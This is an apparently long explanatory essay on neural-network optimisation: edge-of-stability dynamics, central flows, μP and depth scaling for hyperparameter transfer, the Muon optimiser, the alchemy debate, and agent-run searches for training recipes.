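Often several eigenvalues reach the limit, and the oscillations along their directions interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe only the smoothed path. They average the gradient over the oscillation. The term with x averages to zero, but the term with x² does not. If σ² is the average of x² and one unit of time is one step, the smoothed weights follow

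dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

This *central flow* is gradient descent on the loss with a penalty on sharpness. The value of σ² is the one that keeps the sharpness at 2/η. Under the flow, the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½σ²β), so σ² must equal 2α/β. In the narrowing valley, σ² is 2, z stays at 200, and v increases by 0.01 per step. The loss along the flow falls by 0.01 per step, half as fast as it would if z could also keep rising.

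When several eigenvalues are at the limit, σ² becomes a matrix of variances and covariances, which the central flow recomputes continuously by solving a convex problem. When all eigenvalues are below the limit, there is no oscillation, and the central flow is the same as *gradient flow*, the path that gradient descent follows with infinitely small steps.

The loss along the central flow never rises. The loss of the actual run is higher on average, by σ²/η when one eigenvalue is at the limit, because the weights are on the sides of the valley most of the time. An engineer who watches the raw loss therefore sees steady progress combined with the extra loss from the oscillation.

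The flow also separates two effects of a higher learning rate, which moves the weights faster and confines them to flatter regions. This clarifies Ergen and Pilanci's point that step sizes affect which model training produces when the problem is non-convex. Researchers disagree about whether flatter regions give better predictions on new data.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on six small networks: a convolutional network, a residual network, an image transformer, a sequence transformer, and two other sequence models. The tasks were a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting problem. In the image transformer, with η = 0.01, one eigenvalue reached the limit after about 2,900 steps and a second after about 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights and predicted the variance of the oscillation in each direction, while gradient flow moved steadily further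 from the weights.

The match gets worse at very high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with ReLUs, whose kinks violate the derivation's smoothness assumption. It is often worse with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than with squared error. Computing the flow also requires eigenvectors and third derivatives throughout the run, which takes far more compute than training. Central flows can therefore explain what an optimiser did on a small network, but they are impractical for forecasting a large run.

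The derivation of the central flow is informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives it a firmer basis by obtaining the flow as a formal limit of gradient descent. *Edge Flow* (2026) keeps more of the detail by giving the size of the oscillation its own equation, so that the size lags behind the sharpness. This model reproduces the sharpness overshooting 2/η and swinging back, which the central flow smooths out.

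### Adam and small batches

Cohen, Damian and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of gradients. Oscillations stabilise RMSProp in two ways. They push the weights towards flatter regions, as they do in gradient descent, and they enlarge the gradients, which increases v, the running average of squared gradients, and so shortens the steps.

In a simplified version of RMSProp with one v for all the weights, the actual step size η/√v at the edge of stability averages 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever η is. Changing η affects only the strength of the sharpness penalty. A higher η often slows progress at first, but it leads to flatter regions where the optimiser can take longer steps. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the penalty from the flow, training became slower over the long run. Full RMSProp, with a separate step size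 for each weight, behaves similarly.

Cohen and colleagues found that with SGD the sharpness does not always settle at a particular value, and that smaller batches keep it lower. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that a quantity they call batch sharpness does settle at 2/η. It is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. The sharpness of the full loss is generally lower. *Central flows* exist only for full batches so far, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues doubt that SGD always has a single smooth path to oscillate around.

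### Measurements on language models

Most measurements of sharpness come from networks with around 10 million weights. The fast attention code in large models often lacks the second derivatives that the usual method needs. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) avoids second derivatives by testing how far the weights can move along the optimiser's next update before the loss exceeds its current value. If η_c is the learning rate at which this happens, the *critical sharpness* is 2/η_c. Finding η_c usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

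After checking this measure on small image classifiers trained with SGD, they applied it to GPT-style models trained with AdamW. For Adam, the relevant sharpness is that of the Hessian after rescaling by the optimiser's individual step sizes. Its limit is

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the weight decay and β₁ sets how long Adam averages past gradients. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, this is about 38/η. The rescaled sharpness stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and the critical sharpness followed it from slightly below.

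Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and found progressive sharpening throughout its training. This is good evidence that curvature also rises in large models. But critical sharpness measures curvature only in the direction of the update, so it can be well below the largest eigenvalue.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, used a more direct test on models with up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. After they removed the effect of negative curvature, the simulation typically remained stable at the learning rate used in training, but in one example it diverged when they raised the rate by 20 per cent. Most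 checkpoints were therefore at the edge of stability. The exceptions were runs with small batches and periods with a low learning rate, such as the end of a cooldown.

Negative curvature also made the approximation fail. Along a direction with curvature −k, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηk, so the simulated run diverges at any learning rate. Cai and colleagues found such directions in all their pretraining runs, although real training stayed stable. The negative curvature was typically less than a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature. So the loss around the weights is not convex, even where a convex formula predicts a language model's loss curve well.

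### Warmup and clipping

The edge of stability suggests a reason for warmup. Suppose the sharpness is 400 and the target learning rate is 0.01, for which the limit is 200. If the loss is close to quadratic, starting at the full rate multiplies the displacement in the steepest direction by −3 at each step, or by about 59,000 in ten steps. Now suppose the rate rises linearly from zero over 2,000 steps. The limit falls to the sharpness of 400 halfway through, and one step later the displacement is multiplied by only −1.002. The oscillations grow slowly enough for self-stabilisation to lower the sharpness as the limit falls.

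Kalra and colleagues observed this pattern in their GPT-style models, where the rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed level at the constant rate, and rose when the rate decayed. The rise matches what Belloni and colleagues saw during cooldown. These measurements support the explanation, but they do not show that lower sharpness is the only benefit of warmup. The explanation also does not determine the number of warmup steps, which engineers still choose by trial or copy from earlier runs.

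For gradient clipping, the main theoretical argument is a weaker smoothness assumption, due to Zhang and colleagues. In place of a fixed bound M on curvature, they allow the bound to grow with the gradient:

curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇L‖,

where L₀ and L₁ are constants. A cautious learning rate is then about 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇L‖). When the gradient is small, this is nearly constant. When the gradient is large, the rate shrinks in proportion, so that no step is longer than 1/L₁. Clipping has almost the same effect, since it leaves short gradients alone and caps long ones.

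Clipping helps on the loss ½(ab − 1)². From (10, 10), an ordinary step with η = 0.1 raised the loss into the millions. With the gradient clipped to length 1, the same learning rate moves each weight by only 0.07, and the loss falls from about 4,900 to about 4,760. Yet this loss does not satisfy Zhang and colleagues' assumption everywhere, because the gradient is zero along the curve of minima while the sharpness there, t² + 1/t², has no upper limit.

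Measurements on language models give the assumption some support. Shulgin fitted a version with separate constants for each layer to training runs of NanoGPT, a small language model. This version matched the measured smoothness better than a constant bound did, and the fitted constants differed substantially between layers. But Cohen and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for gradient descent implies that the loss falls at every step, which does not happen at the edge of stability. The assumption gives a good reason to shorten steps when gradients are large, but the proof does not describe full-batch training at the learning rates that work best.

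### Why sharpness rises

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops near 2/η, but not why it rises that far. Cohen, Damian and colleagues take the rise as given, because their theory works with any loss function and does not use the network's structure.

*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports experiments in which the sharpness rises more with larger datasets, deeper networks and, under SGD, larger batches. Cohen and colleagues found in their experiments that it rises less in wider networks and on easier tasks. In the lazy limit of infinite width, the Hessian barely changes, so there is no progressive sharpening, which is another difference between that limit and ordinary training.

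Proofs cover only very simple models. For example, *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that a tiny classifier's sharpness rises past 2/η from certain starting points. As the sharpness rises, some of the classifier's outputs move closer to the boundary between the two classes, where the loss function curves most.

Simon and colleagues count the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of what they call learning mechanics. The law is of limited use for choosing a learning rate, though, because gradient descent adjusts the sharpness to fit a wide range of rates, so the relation S ≈ 2/η holds for both good and bad choices. To compare two rates in advance, an engineer would need to know how quickly the loss falls in the region each one allows, and at present the way to find out is to train the network with each rate.

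## The view that settings can be derived from scaling and geometry

Trial runs take little compute on a small network, but the best learning rate for a small network is often wrong for a large one. Some theorists have therefore worked out how the rate should change with the network's size. They ask how much one update should change each layer's output, and leave aside the shape of the loss.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

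The two-weight network from the background section becomes wide if a and b are lists of n numbers instead of single weights. It then has n hidden neurons with no activation functions and computes f(x) = (a·b)x, where a holds the input weights and b the output weights. For one example with input 1 and answer 1, the loss is ½(a·b − 1)². *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a network of this kind to show what goes wrong as n grows.

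Standard initialisation draws the entries of a with variance 1 and those of b with variance 1/n, which keeps the output at a moderate size. It follows that a·a is about n and b·b is about 1. Suppose the output a·b happens to start at zero. The gradient is −b for the input weights and −a for the output weights, so one step with learning rate η changes the output to

(a + ηb)·(b + ηa) = η(a·a + b·b) ≈ η(n + 1).

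The network reaches the answer in one step only if η is 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.01 for 100 neurons and 0.0001 for 10,000. At the rate that suits 100 neurons, the output of a 10,000-neuron network would jump to about 99.

Dividing the learning rate by n prevents the jump but leaves the layers out of balance. The term a·a comes from the change in the output weights, and b·b from the change in the input weights. With 10,000 neurons, the input weights account for only a ten-thousandth of the change in the output, so they hardly change during training.

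The *maximal update parameterisation*, or μP, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021, corrects both faults. It draws the entries of b with variance 1/n², so that b·b is about 1/n, and uses a rate of η/n for the output weights and ηn for the input weights. After one step the output is

(η/n)(a·a) + (ηn)(b·b) ≈ η + η = 2η.

The best η is now ½ at every width, and each layer contributes half of the change. The table gives the rules for deeper networks of width n, with the standard value in brackets where it differs.

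| | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the starting weights | constant | 1/n | 1/n² (1/n) |
| Learning rate for SGD | ηn (η) | η | η/n (η) |
| Learning rate for Adam | η | η/n (η) | η/n (η) |

The rules for Adam differ because its steps are about the same size for every weight. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n signals, so if all its incoming weights move by η in directions that reinforce one another, the sum changes by about ηn. The learning rate η must therefore fall as 1/n. A neuron in the first layer has a fixed number of inputs, so its rate can stay constant.

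Other scalings with width are possible, but Simon and colleagues report that if training doesn't blow up and the network keeps learning, they all lead to either the lazy training limit, in which features stay frozen, or the μP limit, in which they change.

### Tuning on a small model

With μP, an engineer can search for good settings on a small *proxy* model and copy them to the large one. Yang and colleagues tested this on two language models that other teams had already trained.

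| Target | Proxy | Cost of tuning | Loss with transferred settings | Loss with the original settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million | about one pretraining run of BERT-large | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million | 7% of pretraining | 1.98 | 2.03 |

For BERT, they tried 256 combinations of settings on the proxy. Copying settings from the proxy without μP made the large model diverge.

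The two models in the GPT-3 comparison differed in more than their tuning. Yang and colleagues discovered afterwards that their rerun with the original settings had used a different form of attention from the μP model. They had also trained the μP model at higher numerical precision, because it kept diverging at the lower one. The attention and the precision, as well as the tuning, may therefore have contributed to the difference of 0.05. Their method also leaves out settings that mainly limit overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, because the right amount depends on dataset size as well as on the model.

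Stable settings don't guarantee a lower loss. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) describes a sweep over four sizes of a model of user behaviour, from about 10 million to 500 million parameters. The best learning rate varied by a factor of five with the default initialisation and by a factor of two with μP. μP made tuning easier in this sweep, but the default gave the lower loss at every size.

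### Adding layers

μP deals with width, while large models also have more layers. In a transformer, each block adds a correction to the signal x that passes through it. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compare ways of shrinking that correction when there are L layers:

x ← x + L^(−α)·F(x).

Here F is the block and α is between ½ and 1. If the blocks' outputs were unrelated, L of them would add up to about √L times the size of one, and α = ½ would keep the total size the same as depth grows. But training pushes the blocks in related directions, so the changes in their outputs can add up in proportion to L. With α = ½, the learning rate for hidden weights therefore has to fall as 1/√L, so each block's weights move less as the network gets deeper, and the block approaches lazy training. With α = 1, the version Dey and colleagues call CompleteP, the learning rate does not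 need to change with depth.

Earlier work by Yang and others concluded that no value of α allows transfer across depth and that ½ works best in practice. But when Dey and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens, the best learning rate stayed almost the same from 2 to 128 layers with α = 1, and drifted with α = ½ and with plain μP. When they trained for 20 tokens per parameter and tuned the batch size and weight decay, the choice of learning rate mattered much less, but α = 1 still gave the lowest losses.

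At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8 per cent less computation than μP to reach the same loss when each used its best model shape, and 34.4 per cent less for a model with 179 layers. The work also casts doubt on the common rule of making a transformer's width about 100 times its number of layers. That rule follows an older study that used the standard parameterisation, where deep models did worse partly because their settings were wrong for their depth. With CompleteP, a ratio of about 10 was still close to the best.

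### What the proofs of transfer cover

Yang and Hu supported transfer with a heuristic argument. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proved it for networks without activation functions, trained by full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. The proof assumes that the first and last layers are fixed and only the L layers between them are trained.

After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under μP, the coefficient of ηᵏ shrinks with width n as n^(−(k−1)/2), so only the linear term remains in a very wide network, and the loss becomes a parabola in η whose minimum is at the best rate. For a single example whose inputs have an average square of 1, this rate tends to 1/L as the width grows, with an error of order 1/√n. Under the standard parameterisation, the best rate tends to zero.

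Higher powers of η remain after the first step, so there is no simple formula for the best rate at later steps. But Hayou proves that the best rate tends to a positive constant after any fixed number of steps, provided the limiting loss has a single best rate. The theorem does not cover ReLUs or Adam, although the best rate was also stable in experiments with both.

Transfer is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. If the proxy were so wide that its loss had also reached the limit, there would be no point in training a larger model. Yang and colleagues called it a puzzle that the settings converge sooner. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, found in synthetic problems that convergence to a limit does not by itself produce the large savings seen in practice. They conjecture that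 the savings arise when a few directions of the training path, which look much the same at every width, determine the best learning rate. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites a related finding by Noci and colleagues that sharpness is remarkably consistent across widths under μP.

### The part played by weight decay

μP's rules depend on how a layer's weights and updates line up with its inputs. At the start, the weights are random, so most of the n terms in each neuron's sum cancel. An update doesn't have this problem because the gradient is built from the inputs themselves. For its length, it therefore changes the layer's output about √n times as much as the random weights contribute to that output. μP compensates by making the updates of wide layers smaller relative to the weights.

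Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor while training Llama-type language models. It soon fell from its starting value to about 1 at every width. One reason is that trained weights are largely a sum of past updates, so they line up with the inputs too. Another is that each batch held about a million tokens, while no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. With so many tokens per input dimension, different tokens' contributions to an update interfere with one another, an effect that the infinite-width theory leaves out.

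Once the factor is 1, wide and narrow layers need updates of the same relative size, and weight decay can provide them. Suppose AdamW adds an update of length ηs to a matrix W at each step, roughly at right angles to W, while weight decay shrinks W by a factor of 1 − ηλ. The length of W settles where the two effects balance:

2ηλ‖W‖² = η²s².

The relative size of an update is then ηs/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ), which depends only on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. For a network 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16, which makes the relative updates a quarter as large if λ stays the same. Multiplying λ by 16 keeps their size unchanged.

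Kosson and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and the learning rate transferred well only when λ was scaled up. This scaling ends up cancelling μP's reduction of the updates, except at the start of training, where the smaller updates act much like an extra warmup. They replaced μP's scaling of the learning rates with an additional exponential warmup and still got good transfer, although this took some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A longer linear warmup did not work as well.

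In other experiments, most of μP's advantage came from a single rule. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) changes the standard parameterisation into μP one step at a time. The most important step was keeping the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, from shrinking with width. With that change alone, the standard parameterisation matched μP. The one-hidden-layer example had the same problem, an input layer that learned too slowly. The theory therefore correctly identified a fault in the usual settings, even if most of its other corrections matter less.

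### Steepest descent under a chosen norm

μP's rule for Adam also has a geometric meaning. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and it equals the largest singular value. If every entry of an n × n update is η or −η and the signs reinforce one another, its spectral norm is ηn. A rate proportional to 1/n keeps that norm constant. An optimiser could also set the spectral norm of each update directly.

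The method for doing so is steepest descent, which picks the update of a given size that lowers the loss fastest. As Nagwekar (2025) explains in *Towards Guided Descent*, the answer depends on the norm that measures size:

- With ordinary length, the update points along the negative gradient.
- If size means the largest entry, every weight moves by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. This is Adam without its running averages.
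- With the spectral norm, the update depends on the gradient matrix as a whole.

The spectral norm suits a hidden layer because it limits how much the update can change the layer's output for any input. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2025) extends this idea to whole networks by giving each layer a norm that matches its role and combining these into one norm for all the weights. The paper starts from an old point in optimisation theory. A gradient measures loss per unit of weight, so it is a different kind of quantity from the weights and must be converted using a norm before it is subtracted from them.

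To find the spectral update, write the gradient as G = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns uᵢ of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1, as are the columns vᵢ of V, and G turns each vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ, where the singular value σᵢ is the i-th entry of the diagonal matrix Σ. To first order, an update ΔW changes the loss by

Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ·(ΔW vᵢ).

If the spectral norm of ΔW is at most η, the vector ΔW vᵢ has length at most η, so no term can be lower than −ησᵢ. The update ΔW = −ηUVᵀ reaches this limit in every term. Steepest descent therefore keeps the gradient's singular vectors and replaces all its non-zero singular values with 1.

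For example, the 2 × 2 gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Since U and V are equal, UVᵀ is the identity matrix. The spectral update lowers the loss by (3 + 1)η = 4η. An ordinary gradient step with the same spectral norm lowers it by only 3.33η, because most of its movement is along the stronger direction. The sign update has 1 in every entry, and at the same spectral norm it lowers the loss by 3η.

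This calculation determines the direction of the update but not its length. If a penalty of (M/2) times the squared spectral norm replaces the fixed limit, as in the descent lemma, the best length is the sum of the singular values divided by M. Muon omits this factor, so the learning rate and its schedule set the length.

### How Muon approximates the update

Computing a full singular value decomposition for every matrix at every step would be slow. Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, released as an optimiser for hidden layers, uses only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. It keeps a running average of the gradients and divides it by its overall length, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then applies this formula five times:

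X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X.

The formula leaves U and V alone and changes each singular value σ to

3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵.

In the example, the singular values are 0.949 and 0.316 after the division. Five rounds change them to about 0.75 and 1.13, so their ratio goes from 3:1 to about 2:3. A very small singular value grows by a factor of about 3.44 in each round, or nearly 500 over five rounds.

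The results scatter around 1, generally between 0.7 and 1.3 according to Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?*. The blog post *What's Muon?* explains why this does little harm. The Schatten-p norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values. Steepest descent under this norm is ordinary gradient descent when p = 2, and its update approaches UVᵀ as p grows. The updates in between are also steepest descent under some norm.

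Muon's update direction, UVᵀ, comes from the derivation, but much of the rest was found by trial and error. *Newton-Schulz Iteration for the msign Operator (Part 1)* counts the iteration's three coefficients and number of rounds as hyperparameters. Jordan and colleagues recommend defaults of 0.95 for momentum and five rounds, and tell users to tune the learning rate and weight decay. They expect the learning rate to stay the same as the model grows, which fits the theory because the spectral norm of UVᵀ is 1 at any width. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may also avoid the shifting alignment that undermines μP's assumptions, but they did not test this.

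Muon still needs a rule for matrices that aren't square. Suppose a layer has B inputs and A outputs, all of typical size 1. Its input vector then has length √B. For the update to change each output by a fixed amount, the change must have a length proportional to √A, so the spectral norm of the update should be proportional to √(A/B). This is Bernstein's rule, one of three that PyTorch offers:

| Rule | Factor that multiplies UVᵀ | Value for 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs |
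|---|---|---|
| Jordan's original | √max(1, A/B) | 1 |
| Bernstein's | √(A/B) | 0.5 |
| Moonshot's | 0.2√max(A, B) | 12.8 |

The company Moonshot chose its factor to match the typical size of AdamW's updates, so that engineers can reuse a learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW. Doubling both dimensions multiplies Moonshot's factor by 1.41 but leaves the other two unchanged. The geometric argument supports Bernstein's rule, and the main reason to use Moonshot's is convenience.

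In this geometry, weight decay limits the size of the weights. If each update has spectral norm η and weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, the spectral norm of the weights can't grow once it reaches 1/λ, because the decay then removes at least as much as the update adds. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* proves the stronger result that Muon with weight decay implicitly solves the training problem subject to such a limit on the weights.

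### Muon in large models

Jordan and colleagues reported that Muon was over 30 per cent more sample-efficient than AdamW, so it needed at least 23 per cent fewer training examples for the same result. It added less than 3 per cent to the running time and set speed records for training small GPT-2 models. Bernstein and Newhouse report a Muon run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Jordan and colleagues later listed Moonshot's Kimi models among those trained with Muon. According to the tutorial *muon optimizer for dummies*, the largest models trained with it have about a trillion parameters and used a modified version called MuonClip. In 2026 DeepSeek used Muon for most of the weight matrices in V4.1-Flash.

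These models don't use Muon for every parameter. *MuCon* (2026), which combines a variant of Muon with rules for width and depth, keeps AdamW for embeddings, output weights and parameters that are not matrices. The rules for depth also carry over to Muon. In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), the best learning rate for Muon was roughly constant across widths and depths with a version of CompleteP, but not across depths with α = ½. Zhang still called Adam the default for language models in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (August 2026).

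### Constants that the theory leaves open

Scaling rules determine how a setting should change with scale, but the starting value has to come from a search. μP fixes the exponent of n in η/n, but η depends on the data, the architecture and the length of the run. The geometry of the spectral norm does not yield the peak learning rate of 2.6×10⁻⁴ in DeepSeek's run. The rules still save a lot of compute, because the search can use a model more than a hundred times smaller.

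Theory can relate some other settings in the same way. Simon and colleagues explain that for SGD, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path nearly unchanged. For Adam, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. This is because, when noise dominates the gradients, a larger batch also shrinks the running average by which Adam divides, which already lengthens the useful part of each step.

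Momentum is one of the few settings for which theory suggests a value. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Greedy Alignment Principle for Optimizer Hyperparameter Selection*, choose the momentum that lowers the loss fastest at the current step, with a limit on the overall strength of the averaging. If the correlation between gradients k steps apart falls as ρᵏ, the best momentum is ρ. Their method uses gradients measured during training to switch between several candidate values. On CIFAR-100, it reached a test accuracy of 78.06 per cent, compared with 77.57 per cent for the best fixed momentum. The engineer still has to set the learning rate.

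Convergence proofs do little to explain Muon's advantage. Li and Hong (2025), in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon*, analyse two versions of the optimiser, but SGD also has convergence guarantees. Zhang proves that Adam approaches stationary points if it averages squared gradients over a long enough period. Proving that each method converges does not establish which one reaches a given loss first on a language model.

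The choice of norm is also open. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) tests updates that replace Σ with its square root or fourth root instead of removing it. These updates are steepest descent under the Schatten-3 and Schatten-5 norms, so they are as consistent with the geometric argument as Muon is, and choosing among them requires experiments.

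## The view that experiment can lead and theory follow

In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper on random features. The method fixes a random hidden layer and trains only the output weights, which is a convex problem if the penalty on the outputs is convex. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, full of tricks that work well but that nobody properly understands. The neural-network pioneer LeCun called this insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. LeCun argued that engineers usually build something first and theorists explain it later. If that is right, trial and error is a normal stage in a young technology.

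### The alchemy debate

Rahimi and Recht's complaint was narrower than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that they used the word for a way of working that produces practical results. They cared more about better experiments than about more theorems, and they did not want people to invent less. Too often, they wrote, experiment had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". They wanted controlled experiments like a physicist's, simple enough to explain what happens in a complex system.

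In one example from the talk, gradient descent on a two-layer network did not settle at a local minimum. A colleague objected that the condition number, which measures how unevenly a problem stretches different directions, was an extreme 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht repeated the test with 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour. They withdrew another example, in which the fault lay in a software bug and not in the Adam algorithm. A change in rounding had turned one of Adam's settings from 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero.

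They also argued that engineers adjust an architecture until gradient descent or Adam can train it. The surviving architectures suit those optimisers, and training them with a faster optimiser can give worse test error. If so, today's networks train smoothly partly because people discarded the ones that did not, and we can infer little from their success about non-convex losses in general.

LeCun replied that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they have practical importance.

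LeCun also argued that the demand for guarantees had wrongly led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The networks had non-convex losses and no proof of convergence, so researchers turned to "provable" convex methods, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. LeCun compared this to looking for car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

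This is a good argument against rejecting methods that lack proofs, but Rahimi and Recht had not proposed that. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* defends starting under the streetlight, where it is easiest to see, and working outwards when the goal is to understand the terrain and not just find the keys.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Trial and error is practical because small runs predict large ones well, so not every trial has to be full-sized. Simon and colleagues report that, within a family of architectures, the final loss follows a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. Nobody can yet derive the exponents for realistic settings, but an engineer can fit them to a series of small runs and extend the curve to larger ones.

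The best settings also follow fitted curves. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers on small language models. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. In one search for AdamW, doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps and halving the batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

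Many settings could stay the same as the models grew. For each of the others, they fitted the formula

h(N, D) = c₁N^(−A)D^(−B) + c₂,

where h is the best value, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. The fit used twelve combinations of model size and data, with models of up to about 500 million parameters. They then ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters to test the prediction. The loss with the predicted settings was within 0.003 of the best that the search found.

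Such searches take little computation when the models are small. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, so training a model with 130 million parameters takes about 1/85 of the computation needed for one with 1.2 billion. The gain can far outweigh the computation used. Wen and colleagues made training up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a GPT-3 recipe that many optimiser papers had used as their baseline for models of about 100 million parameters.

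### Searching by program and by agent

If a score decides which changes to keep, a computer can run the whole search. In 2023, researchers used a search over programs to discover Lion, an optimiser with the update

w ← w − η·sign(βm + (1 − β)g),

where g is the current batch gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, and β sets how much each counts. Weight decay is a separate term. Every weight moves by the same amount, as in steepest descent when size means the largest entry, so the search arrived at a relative of an update that theory also yields. Lion stores one running average for each weight, while Adam stores two.

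"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" claimed that Lion, the optimiser found by its search, outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks. When Wen and colleagues tuned both optimisers, Lion was at most 5 per cent slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as the models grew. The search had found an optimiser that used less memory than AdamW with little loss of speed.

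AI agents can now search for improvements across a whole training program. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work on a small language model for two days. The agent edited the training code, trained for a few minutes, and kept each change that improved the score. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a larger model, they sped up its training by 11 per cent.

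In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three public training recipes to teams of agents, each agent specialising in an area such as architecture or schedules. No human chose or repaired a trial once the search had started.

| Task | Measure | Start | After the search | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
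| Parameter Golf, a small language model | Bits per byte of text (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12, a language model | CORE benchmark score (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 |
| Airbench96, an image classifier | Seconds to reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 |

Only 45 of the 1,197 trials improved a recipe. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed, broke a size or time limit, or missed the required accuracy. The agents made good use of these failures. In 200 trials on Parameter Golf, agents that could read the results of earlier trials lowered the loss by 0.73 per cent, compared with 0.33 per cent for agents that could not.

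The large gain on NanoChat came partly from faster code. One agent found and replaced a slow routine in the attention layers, and later agents used the time saved to train on more tokens. The starting score also came from a single run. Ning and colleagues say their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as novel as the original transformer. Such agents make trial and error much faster, but a list of successful changes does not explain why they worked.

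Competitions test the same ability. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) measures whether agents can reproduce 19 successive records for training a GPT-2 model quickly, starting each time from the previous record's code. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* (Blanco, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 18 AI models had made 153 autonomous attempts at a similar task set by the company Prime Intellect, for which the record was under 90 seconds.

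An agent can also intervene during a run. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent monitors training and rewrites the optimiser's code, for example to prevent spikes in the loss. On image and language tasks without a tuned recipe, it matched or beat the best off-the-shelf recipe. This is useful for new tasks, but the result doesn't show how the agent compares with a recipe tuned for the task.

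### Claimed speed-ups and tuned baselines

Experiments can easily mislead when the baseline is badly tuned. The loss of a language model falls very slowly as computation increases, with an exponent that may be as low as 0.05. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that a 2 per cent difference in loss then corresponds to about 40 per cent more computation. A poor learning rate that raises the baseline's loss by 2 per cent can therefore make a rival optimiser look 1.4 times as fast.

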